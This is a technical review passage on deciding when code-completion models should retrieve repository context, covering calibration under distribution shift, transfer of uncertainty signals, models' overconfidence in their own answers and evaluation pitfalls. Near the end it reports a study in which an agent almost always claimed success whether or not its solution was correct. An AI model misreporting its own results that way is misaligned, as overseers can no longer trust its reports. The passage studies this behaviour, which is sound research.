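If the mix of requests has changed but the chance that retrieval helps with any given request has not, a team can reweight its calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration case by the likelihood ratio *w*(*x*), which is how common such a request is in the new code divided by how common it was in the old. This restores the guarantee if the ratio is known and the calibration data include every kind of request that occurs in the new code. A team can estimate the ratio from unlabelled requests, but this adds some error. If the old code contained no calls to the private framework, reweighting cannot correct for that gap.

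Reweighting also reduces the effective size of the calibration set. A common rule of thumb, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) recommends for judging this loss, estimates this size as (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². Suppose that 450 of 500 calibration cases are ordinary calls and 50 are framework calls, and the new code reverses these proportions. Each ordinary call then gets a weight of 1/9 and each framework call a weight of 9, so the effective size is about 62. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which some bounds treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller because one rare group of cases has become 21 times as common.

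If only the share of requests that benefit from retrieval has changed, the Bayes correction applies, and a team can estimate the new share, π′, without labels. Suppose the gate searched for 70% of the calibration requests that benefited and 20% of the others. If it searches for 60% of requests in the new project, then 0.7π′ + 0.2(1 − π′) = 0.6, so π′ is 80%. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) gives a method for updating such an estimate while the system is in use. But the search rate alone cannot show that only the share has changed, because a framework that made the model unsure about everything could also push the rate to 60%.

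After a change of retriever or generator, old labels are of little use, so the team has to recalibrate on recent local data. It can make new labels by cutting gaps in recently written files, as Wu and colleagues did for Repoformer, but with the generator, retriever and index that its programmers use. This relies on next month's requests resembling last month's, and on finished code with lines removed resembling code that someone is still writing. Gaps from the same file are not independent, so 500 gaps from five files provide much less evidence than 500 from different projects.

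How much data a team needs depends on the decision. To bring Hoeffding's margin down to 5 points with 90% confidence, it needs 461 skipped searches. If the gate skips half of its searches, that means about 920 requests, each completed twice. Coarser choices need less data. In *CARET*, Wang and colleagues used a tenth of each benchmark (at least 30 tasks) to choose which of two retrieval methods to try first. They did this with three random samples from each of three benchmarks, and all nine choices matched the best choice for the full benchmark.

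Recalibration has to use data from the setting and retrieval stage in which the gate will be used. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, fitted one correction per model to pooled questions from two datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and let the system answer once its corrected confidence reached 70%. With Mistral Small 4, 83.1% of the answers given were right on HotpotQA, but only 45.5% on MuSiQue. The correction was fitted to answers that the models gave without retrieved text, and after three rounds of retrieval it widened the gap between confidence and accuracy for all three models tested. Chhikara recommends choosing thresholds separately for each domain and estimating the value of another search separately from confidence. If the confidence score no longer ranks cases well, the gate needs a new score or retraining, because recalibration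 cannot fix the ranking.

When reference solutions are unavailable, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) recalibrates confidence by generating two responses to each calibration prompt and recording whether they agree. One comparison gives little information, but the average over many prompts shows how often a response with a given score would agree with a second response to the same prompt. The method assumes that the prompts come from the new setting, and it calibrates the score to consistency, not correctness. A code model that leaves out `scope` in every call to `gateway.fetch` would therefore still appear reliable.

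Online adjustment does not assume that future requests resemble past ones. Suppose the target is that at most 10% of skipped searches would have helped. The system lowers the threshold by 0.009 after each miss, meaning a skipped search that would have helped, and raises it by 0.001 after each correct skip. These changes cancel out when one skipped search in ten is a miss. The threshold follows changes in the code with some delay. If the score stops ranking requests usefully, the threshold may fall until the gate searches nearly every time. The method also requires knowing whether skipped searches would have helped, which the system can find out only by running some of them anyway.

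## How self-assessment holds up under distribution shift

A team needs examples of its programmers' code to recalibrate a gate, and it may have none when it first installs a tool. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues introduced selective question answering under domain shift, in which a system gets a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions and has to choose which to answer. They found that examples from a different unfamiliar source can partly make up for the missing ones.

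The experiments used BERT, a small language model, trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each test was half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other sets, such as trivia or questions about news stories. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions and 18% to 48% of those in the other sets, so refusing every question from outside SQuAD would have discarded many correct answers.

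The simplest confidence score was the probability the model gave its own answer. Kamath and colleagues compared it with a calibrator, a collection of decision trees that predicts whether an answer is right. Its inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest answer probabilities. One version of the calibrator learned from SQuAD alone, and another also learned from an unfamiliar set that was not in the test. Averaged over all 20 pairings of the five sets, the systems could answer these shares of the questions:

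| Confidence score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and another unfamiliar set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator helped because the model's probabilities were wrong in different ways for different sources. When the model gave an answer a probability of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions, so no single threshold suited both. The calibrator could use passage length, which varies between sources, to adjust for the source. Without that input, the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. When all the test questions came from one source, the calibrator had almost no advantage over the model's own probability.

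More than two thirds of the gain at 80% accuracy came from the calibrator itself, before it saw any unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar data helped most when it resembled the test questions. For example, TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets from the web, and each helped with the other. No other set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. If samples from the test source were available, retraining the question-answering model on them worked better than training a calibrator.

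A retrieval gate could use similar clues, such as how many names in the current file come from the project's own modules. It would have to learn how these clues relate to the benefit of retrieval, a relationship Kamath and colleagues did not study.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) calibrated image classifiers' probabilities on ordinary pictures, then tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur. Calibration was good on undistorted pictures, but the error rose sharply as the distortion grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave better calibration under distortion, and five networks gave most of the improvement. A completion tool would need to run several models to use this method.

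### How stable accuracy can hide a failing gate

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether retrieval gates trained on one question dataset work on others. For each of the 27 uncertainty scores in their comparison, they trained a classifier on one dataset to decide when to retrieve, then tested it on the other five. They did not include the eight published systems from the comparison in this test. The scores mostly did not depend on the training data, so the experiment largely tested whether a threshold learned on one dataset works on another.

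Answer accuracy held up well, with a relative loss usually below 4%. The average change for each score ranged from a loss of 3.6% to a gain of 0.8%. Self-knowledge declined more, as the classifiers became worse, sometimes much worse, at predicting which questions the model could answer without retrieval, and none improved. The gates also tended to trigger more searches, and the number of searches changed by a larger percentage than either accuracy or self-knowledge.

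Differences in difficulty between the datasets probably explain much of the extra searching, because a classifier trained on questions the model usually gets wrong will learn to search nearly every time. Without retrieval, the model answered 64% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 11% of MuSiQue questions, and it failed on more than half of the questions in five of the six datasets.

The small loss in accuracy is less reassuring than it looks. The table shows the results for similarity among sampled answers, one of the better scores. The last column is the gate's original accuracy adjusted by the reported percentage change.

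| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Gate trained on this dataset | Gate trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 30.6% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 64.6% | 62.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6% | 37.3% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 40.0% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.8% |

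On TriviaQA, the gate lost 2.2 points, or 3.4% of its accuracy. It had originally beaten never retrieving by only one point, so after the transfer it did worse than never retrieving. On four of the six datasets, the transferred gate did worse than the better of the two fixed policies. The 8% gain on MuSiQue is four questions out of 500. With so few questions, many of these differences could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that selective retrieval still improved accuracy after the transfer.

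A gate could stop deciding when to search and still pass an accuracy test. If this gate had searched for every question, it would have lost 1.9% of its accuracy on average across the six datasets, and none on HotpotQA or MuSiQue. But on TriviaQA, where it originally searched for 22% of the questions, it would have run more than four times as many searches.

The same can happen with code. Retrieval made no difference to whether StarCoder 16B passed the tests on 386 of RepoEval's 455 functions, so a gate's decisions on those functions don't affect the pass rate. Replacing the gate with a coin toss would give an expected pass rate of 38.8%, only four points below always retrieving. A transfer test should therefore also report how often the gate retrieves, and compare the gate with a random one that retrieves equally often.

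### Early tests on code

Li, Chen and Yang (2021), in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, trained small neural networks on Java files and tested them on later versions of the same projects, on other projects and on files by other programmers. One network guessed a method's name from its body, and the other filled in missing code. Their accuracy fell by less than 3% on versions up to seven years newer, presumably because much of a project's code doesn't change between versions. On other projects, the completion network's accuracy fell by 17% to 23% and the naming network's by 4% to 58%.

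Li, Chen and Yang also compared five uncertainty scores. On familiar code, the completion network's highest probability separated right completions from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, while a score based on randomly switching off parts of the network did no better than chance. On the naming task, however, the switching-off score usually did better than the highest probability. All five scores became less reliable as the networks' accuracy fell on new code.

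The uncertainty scores also barely distinguished new code from familiar code, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 when the completion network was applied to a new project. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's models, but the results show that a model's uncertainty need not rise noticeably on code from a new project.

Unfamiliar names may be harder for a model than unfamiliar authors. *CodeS* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested how well neural networks recognise which programming exercise a program solves. A simple network's accuracy fell by at most 10 points on programs by new authors, but by 23 to 36 points on programs with an unusual mix of tokens. Models pretrained on large amounts of text or code were much more robust. On the largest Python collection, their accuracy stayed above 88% on the unusual programs, while the two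 simple networks reached at most 53%. A private framework also introduces unusual names, but understanding calls to it may require code from other files, which these exercises did not require.

### Which signals survive a new language or benchmark

Campos, Klassert and Ulges tested two much larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (November 2026). Each model wrote ten programs per problem, then read each program and answered Yes or No to whether it was correct. The researchers ran the programs on tests to determine which were correct.

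The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call libraries. To change only the language, Campos and colleagues used 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. No problem appeared in both training and testing, even in different languages. They compared six signals:

- Confidence is the probability the model gives to its one-word answer.
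- The probe reads the model's internal state just before it answers.
- Linear artificial tomography (LAT) finds the main direction in which internal states differ between right and wrong programs for the same problem.
- The value probe reads only six numbers derived from the internal state. The researchers look for six numbers that control the answer, so that copying them from one program's run into another's makes the second answer match the first.
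- Counterfactual simulation copies those six numbers into 16 other runs and measures how strongly they pull the answers towards Yes or No.
- EigenScore measures how much the model's internal states vary across several programs for the same problem. It needs no labelled examples.

The table gives the AUROCs of the first five signals for telling correct programs from incorrect ones. In the columns for a new language or benchmark, the training data came from a different language or benchmark.

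| Signal | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench, trained there | LiveCodeBench, trained on BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, trained there | BigCodeBench, trained on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Coder** | | | | | | |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| LAT | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
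| Counterfactual simulation | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Value probe | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| **gpt-oss** | | | | | | |
| Confidence | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Probe | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| LAT | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Value probe | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

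In a new language, the trained signals lost much of their advantage over confidence. LAT, counterfactual simulation and the value probe stayed about 0.05 ahead of confidence for Qwen, but no trained signal was significantly better than confidence for gpt-oss.

Confidence looks perfectly stable in this table largely because of how the test works. Only one number can be tuned, and it adjusts all the probabilities. Each language also counts equally in both averages, so the two are bound to be nearly identical. This stability does not mean that confidence works equally well in every language.

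Results on BigCodeBench were weak, between 0.58 and 0.69, wherever the training data came from, so the main problem on these practical tasks was the signals themselves. Changing benchmarks mattered more on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen's probe fell from 0.84 to 0.70 when trained on BigCodeBench.

A retrieval gate usually has to decide before the model writes any code. Campos and colleagues tested a probe under the same constraint, which reads the model's internal state at the end of the problem description. For Qwen, the probe's AUROC was 0.89 in a familiar language and 0.76 in a new one; for gpt-oss, it was 0.72 and 0.67. The probe could only identify which problems the model tended to fail, since there was no program yet to assess.

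Even signals based on the finished program mostly reflected how difficult the problem was. In a new language, their AUROC for separating correct from incorrect programs for the same problem was only 0.58 to 0.64. This is a serious weakness in a system that chooses between drafts, as CARD does. It matters less for a gate, which makes one decision per request and mainly has to distinguish between requests.

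Agreement among several programs was not a reliable alternative. EigenScore predicted whether Qwen would solve a problem at least half the time with an AUROC of 0.50 on LiveCodeBench and 0.66 on BigCodeBench. For gpt-oss, the AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.52. Gros and Devanbu got better results from agreement, but they compared the drafts' text line by line.

Campos and colleagues also tested whether the signals could tell when the model's Yes or No was right. This matters if a system uses the model's verdict to decide whether to keep a draft. The AUROCs were:

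| Signal | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench, trained there | LiveCodeBench, trained on BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, trained there | BigCodeBench, trained on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Coder** | | | | | | |
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
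| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| **gpt-oss** | | | | | | |
| Confidence | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Value probe | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The six-number methods were the most robust for Qwen when the language changed. Across the six pairs of languages, the value probe beat the better of confidence and the ordinary probe by an average of 0.04, a statistically significant difference. Neither six-number method had a significant lead for gpt-oss. In some layers of that model, copying the six numbers changed the answer as intended more than 90% of the time, yet the numbers were almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right, so the part of a model that controls its verdict need not contain information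 about whether the verdict is reliable. No signal transferred reliably between the two benchmarks on this task.

These AUROCs do not show whether a threshold would still work, and the models' verdicts suggest that it might not. From LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, the share of Qwen's programs that failed the tests rose from 45% to 60%, but the share that Qwen itself rejected fell from 42% to 28%. A gate that searched whenever Qwen rejected its draft would therefore search less often on BigCodeBench, where Qwen failed more often. With gpt-oss, the failure rate rose from 20% to 54%, but the rejection rate rose only from 55% to 57%.

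All these problems are self-contained, with no repository to search, so the signals estimate *u*, the chance of failure without retrieval. The study does not show whether a signal that still predicts failure in a new language would also predict the benefit of retrieval.

### Repoformer with other languages, retrievers and generators

Repoformer's gate predicts the benefit of retrieval directly, so its transfer tests are more relevant to deciding when to search. The gate has shown some ability to handle new projects. It beat random choice on CrossCodeLongEval in repositories outside its training data, though the language was the same and the gaps to fill were chosen in the same way.

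Wu and colleagues tested other languages on CrossCodeEval. They also trained a multilingual Repoformer on Python, Java, C# and TypeScript. The 1B models had these edit similarities:

| Language | StarCoderBase, never retrieving | StarCoderBase, always retrieving | Repoformer, trained on Python | Repoformer, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 68.83 | 71.57 | 71.29 | 71.55 |
| Java | 73.60 | 74.54 | 75.12 | 75.92 |
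| C# | 79.30 | 79.04 | 83.08 | 84.44 |
| TypeScript | 67.09 | 67.66 | 69.90 | 70.07 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that both the model's self-evaluation and its completion ability transfer well across languages, but the table supports this only for completion. It compares Repoformer with StarCoderBase, which had no extra training in filling gaps, and it has no results in Java, C# or TypeScript for a Repoformer that always retrieves. How much the model's decisions about when to retrieve contribute in these languages is therefore unknown.

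The gains suggest that the extra training matters more than the gate. The Python-trained model gained 4 points in C#, a language absent from its fine-tuning data, and lost 0.3 points in Python. A gate is unlikely to work best in a language it wasn't trained on. Training on all four languages helped the 1B model in every language, but the multilingual 3B model did worse than the Python-trained 3B model in all four.

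CrossCodeEval is also a poor test of a retrieval gate because its cases are preselected. A better test would use ordinary requests in each language and compare the same Repoformer model under four conditions: never retrieving, always retrieving, using the gate, and retrieving at random as often as the gate does.

The tests with a new retriever do include the same model with constant retrieval. Wu and colleagues replaced word matching with UniXcoder embeddings and obtained these results for the 1B Repoformer:

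| Task and retriever | Always retrieve, edit similarity | Gate, edit similarity | Requests with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, word matching | 72.02 | 72.72 | 61% |
| Function calls, embeddings | 71.69 | 72.39 | 61% |
| Lines, word matching | 75.91 | 76.00 | 62% |
| Lines, embeddings | 75.25 | 75.65 | 62% |

The gate's only input is the current file, so its retrieval rate stays the same when the retriever changes, and the constant rate is no evidence that the gate adapts. The edit similarities are more informative, because they show that decisions learned with one retriever still gave slightly better results with another retriever than always retrieving did.

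This change was mild, however, because both retrievers look for code that resembles the lines before the gap, and their average results differ by less than a point. The change from BM25 to DraCo in *CARET* would be a much harder test, because it removed nearly all the benefit of searching on RepoEval's function calls, and Repoformer would still search for 61% of those calls.

Wu and colleagues also had the 1B Repoformer decide when to retrieve for six larger generators, including StarCoder, two Code Llama models and a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Compared with always retrieving, this raised edit similarity in all 12 combinations of generator and task, by 0.16 to 1.02 points, and cut waiting time by 18% to 32%. Because each comparison uses the same generator, the gains in similarity must come from Repoformer's decisions or from chance. The paper gives no margins of error, but gains in all 12 combinations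 would be unlikely if those decisions made no difference.

Comparing the gate with random choice makes its skill clearer. On function calls, StarCoderBase 7B scores 70.79 without retrieval and 73.65 when it always retrieves. Retrieving for a random 61% of requests should give about 72.5, but retrieving when Repoformer selected it gave 74.10. For StarCoder 16B, random choice should give about 73.1, and Repoformer's selection gave 74.84. Some of what the small model learned about when retrieval helps evidently applies to larger models too. This makes sense because whether a gap depends on another file is partly a property of the code rather than of the model filling it.

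These results still do not show that the gate searches the right amount for each generator. All 12 tests use Python code from RepoEval, and the generators date from 2023 or earlier. With a fixed threshold, the gate triggers a search for the same 61% of function calls whichever model writes the code. A stronger generator would have to wait for every one of those searches, even if it could complete many of the calls from the current file.

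## When a model grades its own answers

The 1B Repoformer can decide whether to search for context when StarCoder 16B writes the code. More often a single model does both, and in some systems it also judges the finished code. These are three different tasks. Writing the code means producing a completion such as `item.price, order.currency)`, judging it means estimating whether it is right, and deciding whether to search means predicting whether code from other files would improve it.

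A system that drafts an answer first and searches when confidence is low uses its estimate of whether the draft is correct to decide whether it needs retrieved context. If the same model writes and grades the draft, its grades tend to be wrong on the same requests as its answers.

### An invented helper

Suppose the programmer now wants to print the order total on a receipt. The repository has a function for this, `render_amount(cents, currency)`, but the model is given only the current file and writes `format_price(total, order.currency)`, which calls a function that doesn't exist. The name is plausible because many public projects have a function with a similar name. If the system then uses the same model to check the line, the check relies on the same training on public code that made the line probable.

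Code models do invent functions and packages. *Enhancing Project-Specific Code Completion by Inferring Internal API Information* (2025) shows a model calling a nonexistent function and filling in the parameters incorrectly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model recommended 100,896 software packages, of which 48,330 did not exist.

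A hypothetical example shows why this matters for a gate. A model writes 100 completions, and 30 are wrong. Ten of these contain slips, such as a misspelt variable, which the model can recognise on a second look. The other 20 contain bad calls to helpers whose definitions the model has not seen. When the model grades its completions, it rejects eight of the slips, two of the bad calls and five of the 70 right completions. Its verdicts are correct 75% of the time. But a gate that searched after every rejection would run 15 searches, and only two would be for bad calls, which are the errors that other files could correct.

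A model that decides whether to retrieve context can avoid this problem because it only has to recognise that a line like this one usually depends on another file, even when its confidence in the completion is high.

### The same answer, presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model is more confident in an answer merely because the answer appears to be its own. A chat model receives a conversation divided into the user's messages and its own. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and presented each of the four options as the answer, once in the model's message and once in the user's, with identical content. They then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. Because they used all four options, the test included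 answers the model would not have chosen.

They used small and large versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and repeated the test with GPT-5.2. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

| How the researchers measured confidence | Average of six open models | Lowest and highest | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 15.8 | 7.0 to 31.2 | 7.6 |
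| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 to 35.4 | 11.2 |
| Seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 2.5 to 46.1 | 22.2 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. For the open models, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, depending on the method, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own.

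The proposed remedy is to put the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. This needs no retraining, and it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 10 to 26 points on MMLU. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, though it was close to zero for some models.

None of the tasks involved code. A threshold tuned on labelled requests would already account for a bias that raised every score equally. The remedy also cannot supply missing information, so `format_price(total, order.currency)` looks just as plausible in the user's message.

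*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar effect in mathematics. Models corrected errors in text presented as someone else's but left the same kinds of error in their own output. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after an error prompted more corrections, so the models could often fix mistakes they had left alone.

### Do models prefer their own code?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own programs with those of seven other models. The problems came from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more thorough tests. When only one of the two programs passed, the models that solved more problems were better at picking the right program, with a correlation of 0.90. Most of the strongest models' preference for their own code was therefore justified. But when their own program failed and the other passed, large models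 such as Qwen2.5-72B still chose their own about 50% to 75% of the time. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

A judge may also choose a wrong program because it cannot solve the problem, whoever wrote the program. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference across nine datasets.

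On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B put the average probability that its own failing program was the better one at 25.8%, 10.3 points higher than for other models' failing programs. These are average probabilities, not shares of verdicts, so they cannot be compared with Chen and colleagues' figures. Seven of the 11 judges still preferred their own code by a statistically significant margin of between 1 and 10 points. Most of the problem therefore comes from the difficulty of the tasks. A model that cannot write the right program often cannot recognise it either, and replacing it with another judge that fails on the same problems would not help much.

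Models could show the remaining preference without recognising their own work. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models had to pick their own program from a pair. Those whose program was longer in at least 89% of pairs picked correctly 79% to 84% of the time. Those whose program was longer in at most 11% of pairs picked correctly only 29% to 41% of the time, well below chance. Most of the models apparently chose the longer and better-documented program.

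### Coding agents judging their own patches

Overconfidence is easier to see on larger programming tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three agents 100 tasks that each required changes to several files. A second agent running the same model could read the repository but not run the code, and estimated the chance of success either before the first agent started or after seeing its patch:

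| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after seeing the patch | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch raises the judge's confidence. If so, a retrieval gate can decide before there is a draft with little disadvantage. Self-preference does not explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

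Asking the second agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates. With Claude, it also raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, though the increase could be due to chance. With GPT, estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, so an ordinary recalibration would have worked better.

### Retrying without outside feedback

In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Retrieval could supply the information needed to correct an error, but a system that relies on the model's own judgement to decide when to retrieve will not do so unless the model first detects the error.

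Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tested retries on code with three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. After a model had written a program, a probe estimated uncertainty from the model's internal state. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system generated new programs until the estimate fell below it, with a limit of five attempts. This lowered the share of correct programs by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. Rakasi and colleagues explain that the retries tended to replace right programs with wrong ones.

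The individual results are imprecise. The reported changes on HumanEval are all multiples of 1/31, which implies a test set of 31 problems and losses of only one to three programs per model.

When unit tests decided whether to retry, the share of correct programs rose by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and by 8 to 20 points on BigCodeBench. However, the same tests evidently also scored the final programs, so retrying could not have lowered the score. The method would keep any program that passed on the first attempt, and each retry gave a failed program another chance to pass. The paper's best uncertainty score, which it calls P(True), has a similar flaw. It is the share of sampled programs that pass the tests, so its strong correlation with correctness doesn't show whether the model can judge its own answers.

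### Where self-evaluation does predict correctness

Despite these failures, a model's judgement of its own code can be informative. In the study by Campos and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder's confidence indicated fairly well which of its LiveCodeBench programs were correct. Its Yes-or-No verdicts were less useful. Averaging the share of correct programs accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected gave between 57% and 74% for the two models tested, compared with 50% for guessing. A gate should therefore use the verdict's probability rather than the verdict itself.

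A model's internal states can contain more information about correctness than its answer does. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes earlier work in which internal states ranked correct programs above incorrect ones, while the model's output probabilities and stated confidence did not.

Models can also be too critical of their own code. In the study by Campos and colleagues, the other model, gpt-oss, rejected far more of its LiveCodeBench programs than actually failed, perhaps partly because the researchers made it answer without reasoning first. A gate that applied a fixed threshold to such judgements would trigger retrieval too often.

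Judging is harder in a repository because a call's correctness may depend on a file the model has not seen.

### How a gate's evaluation can become circular

Researchers often use the generator itself to label whether retrieval helped. CodeFilter's labels, for instance, depend on how much a snippet raises the generator's probability for the reference code. A programmer wrote the reference, so these labels don't depend on the model alone. But researchers who judge a gate's accuracy by its agreement with the labels are partly comparing the model with itself. Li and colleagues avoided this by also measuring how many finished completions matched the reference exactly.

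Without a reference answer, the evaluation becomes fully circular. Suppose a team counts retrieval as helpful whenever it raises the model's confidence in its own completion. Retrieving an outdated one-argument definition, `def to_cents(amount):`, might raise the probability of the closing bracket in `item.price)` from 55% to 95%. The team would count this as a success even though the program crashes.

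Measuring similarity to the reference instead of whether the code works creates a milder problem. Wu and colleagues used edit similarity both to train Repoformer's gate and to report most of their results. A gate that retrieves whenever doing so makes the output look more like the reference will score well on that measure, whether or not the code works.

*PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, gives some support for similarity as a measure. It found that models that write more correct code also tend to stay closer to the reference solutions. But that result compares whole models, and a gate has to decide correctly on individual requests.

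Choosing the threshold on the test data can also make a gate look better than it is. Wu and colleagues write that their thresholds "generally work well", but do not say which data they tried them on. They may have used the 500 repositories they had set aside for validation.

The possible bias is large compared with what a gate can gain. For StarCoder 16B, retrieval changed the result on 69 of RepoEval's 455 functions, and even a perfect gate would gain only 3.5 percentage points. Suppose a gate skips half of the searches and its true accuracy equals that of always retrieving. It will skip retrieval for about 35 of those 69 functions. If gains and losses are equally likely, the net result will typically vary by √35, or about six functions (1.3 points). The best of 20 such independent gates would appear about 2.4 points better than always retrieving. The real bias would be smaller, because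 thresholds on a single score give overlapping decisions.

### Checks from outside the model

An outside check helps most when it uses information that the model lacked. A type checker, which looks for undefined names and mismatched data types without running the program, can read the definitions in the whole repository. In the shop example, the main options have different blind spots:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
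|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | `format_price` does not exist; `to_cents(item.price)` lacks an argument | `item.cost` in place of `item.price`, if both are numbers |
| Unit tests | all three errors, if a test runs the line and checks the result | errors in code or cases that no test covers |
| A different model | errors that only the first model makes | errors that both models make |

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, measured how many errors static analysis tools catch in Python code that uses libraries. The tools caught 16% to 70% of all errors, depending on the model and benchmark. After inspecting the code by hand, the researchers estimated that the most any such tool could catch was between 48.5% and 77%. The tools also raised many false alarms. On BigCodeBench, the type checker Pyright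 caught 20% of GPT-4's faulty programs, and only 34% of the programs it flagged were faulty.

A check can catch every case of an error if the error is narrow enough. *PackMonitor* (2026) compares package names with a list of valid ones while the model is writing, which reduced invented packages to zero. It cannot detect when an existing package is the wrong one for the task.

Code that runs can still do the wrong thing. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on tasks in business software. The software rejected malformed requests but accepted poor business decisions. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was correct.

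Unit tests are the best available standard, but they need checking too. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests in CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python functions. Of the 230 Java problems, 20 had a reference solution that failed its own tests. Of the remaining 210, 26 had tests so weak that an empty function or a single trivial return statement passed.

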